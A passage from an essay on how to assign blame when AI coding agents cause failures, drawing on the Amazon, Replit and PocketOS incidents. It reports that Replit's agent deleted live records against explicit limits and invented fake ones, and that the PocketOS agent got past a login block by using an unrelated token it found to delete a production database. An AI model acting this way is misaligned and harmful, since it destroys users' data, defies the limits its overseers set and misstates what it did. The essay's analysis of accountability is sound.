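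In a blog post, Amazon called reports of new approval rules false. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that its systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have". This explanation is better than the one in February because it includes the company's systems among the causes.

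The reports and the denial may both be partly true. A plan in an email may never become a rule. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website, but that friction could take other forms. The peer review that Amazon announced in February doesn't contradict the denial, since it applied to production access at AWS whether or not an engineer used AI. An investigator would need the email and the rules in force on a given day to settle the question.

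Such a rule could easily turn senior engineers into named supervisors of other people's agents. Suppose one of them signs for eight colleagues who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, a proper review would take 20 hours a day. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that some people already rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If the senior engineers did the same, the rule would only put their names on changes they had not reviewed.

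### When the person in charge is the owner

The people in charge of the agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases had chosen the tools themselves and had no manager above them. Many critics said they deserved the blame, and that criticism is stronger here than against an employee.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with Replit's agent and had written his most important limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, according to Tech Policy Press, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, and it also invented about 4,000 user records. Lemkin had already begun to lose trust in the agent, so a critic can fairly ask why he let it keep working on data he cared about. But he had told it what not to do, and Replit had built a product that let the agent violate those limits. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the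 company would separate test databases from live ones.

The PocketOS case has a much better public record because both sides published long accounts. On 24 April 2026, Crane's company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment when a login problem stopped the agent. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and deleted the storage volume with the live data in nine seconds. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters.

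Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. The most popular response on X was that the disaster was "100% this guy's fault", which Boran (2026) called harsh but "not entirely wrong". The substitution test helps if we apply it separately to each of Crane's decisions.

Storing the token looks like a mistake that many competent people would make. Crane says he created it to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete a database. He also says that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane therefore had limited control over this danger, which Railway had created.

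Crane's critics are right about the backups. By his own account, Railway documented that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and his most recent usable copy was three months old. A competent owner whose customers depend on a database would normally keep a recent copy with a different company, and nobody stopped Crane from doing so. The missing copy didn't cause the deletion, but it turned a short interruption into a weekend of rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

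Railway contributed to the harm as well. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion instruction sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to those instructions after the incident, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the company "appears to admit some culpability". The change protects every customer, including those who store their tokens insecurely.

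Railway also recovered the data from separate disaster backups, which the deletion had made look unavailable. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the incident, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. An investigator who reported then would have been wrong about something as basic as whether the data was gone for good.

Owners don't always blame the supplier. Nolan describes the engineer Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent erased a live website and its database after a setup mistake on his new laptop. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Blaming himself seems fair, since he could have kept those checks. But Grigorev and Crane could both give the first account of what happened, which an employee usually can't do. After a failure at the wholesale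 company, the company would write that account.

Using the case against Crane as a precedent against the wholesale employee would therefore be a mistake. Crane answers for the backups because he could have paid for better ones, a choice she didn't have.

### How responsibility thins out

In all these cases, several people made decisions that helped cause the loss, and each can say their own part was small. This is the "responsibility cascade" described in the journal Digital Society, and the wholesale company is a clear example.

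Each party can argue that it played only a limited part. The manager asked for a tidy database, and the IT department turned on a permission the manager wanted. The builder made a general-purpose agent and had never seen these customers. The employee was supervising, but she was looking at a refund. Giessler (2026) summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that responsibility spreads across the agent, the user, the operator and the developer until it is "too thin to function".

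But even when responsibility is spread thinly, contracts can concentrate it again. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI tools and found that they treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the result however many steps the agent took alone. *Where Accountability Lives* compared such terms with nine events in software development, such as an approval. Five of the nine didn't appear in any of the 18 legal documents it collected. A cascade can therefore end in a moral crumple zone, because the terms assign responsibility to a person without mentioning most of the moments when that person might have exercised control.

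*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes recording separately who is responsible for starting an action, approving the plan, making the change and deploying it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) similarly calls for recording the origins of an agent's actions across its whole life cycle. Such records would have settled several open questions about Kiro, including who approved the deletion and who set the role. They can't show whether an approval was careful, so they don't replace the substitution test.

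The cascade is also less of a problem if we stop treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among people. A manager who gives agents a dangerous permission is no less careless because the IT department carried out the order without protest. Both can be fully at fault for their own decisions. Shares matter when a court divides compensation, but an internal investigation can judge each decision separately. Sometimes everyone will pass the substitution test and nobody will deserve blame, but the company still has to compensate the customer and fix the system.

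### Investigating a larger fleet

All of these incidents involved one agent or a few. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no detailed public account of a failure in which one named person was supervising dozens of agents. Such a failure may have happened without becoming public. Amazon's own report on the Kiro outage was internal, and few companies would volunteer a similar one about a larger fleet.

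The procedure should still work for a fleet, but the investigator has to reconstruct what all the agents were doing. Looking only at the agent that failed makes the supervisor's job seem much easier than it was. In the hour before the bad merge, the wholesale company's twenty agents would have taken about 75 consequential actions, and the employee could have properly reviewed at most 20 of them.

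The investigator also has to check whether the failure began with a different agent. One agent may have changed a supplier's name, which led another to treat two firms as duplicates an hour later. The second agent's log would look normal, and so would the employee's decision to trust it. To find the cause, someone has to combine all twenty logs by customer record and read them in order. This could take days, but the manager may want a name for the incident form by that evening.
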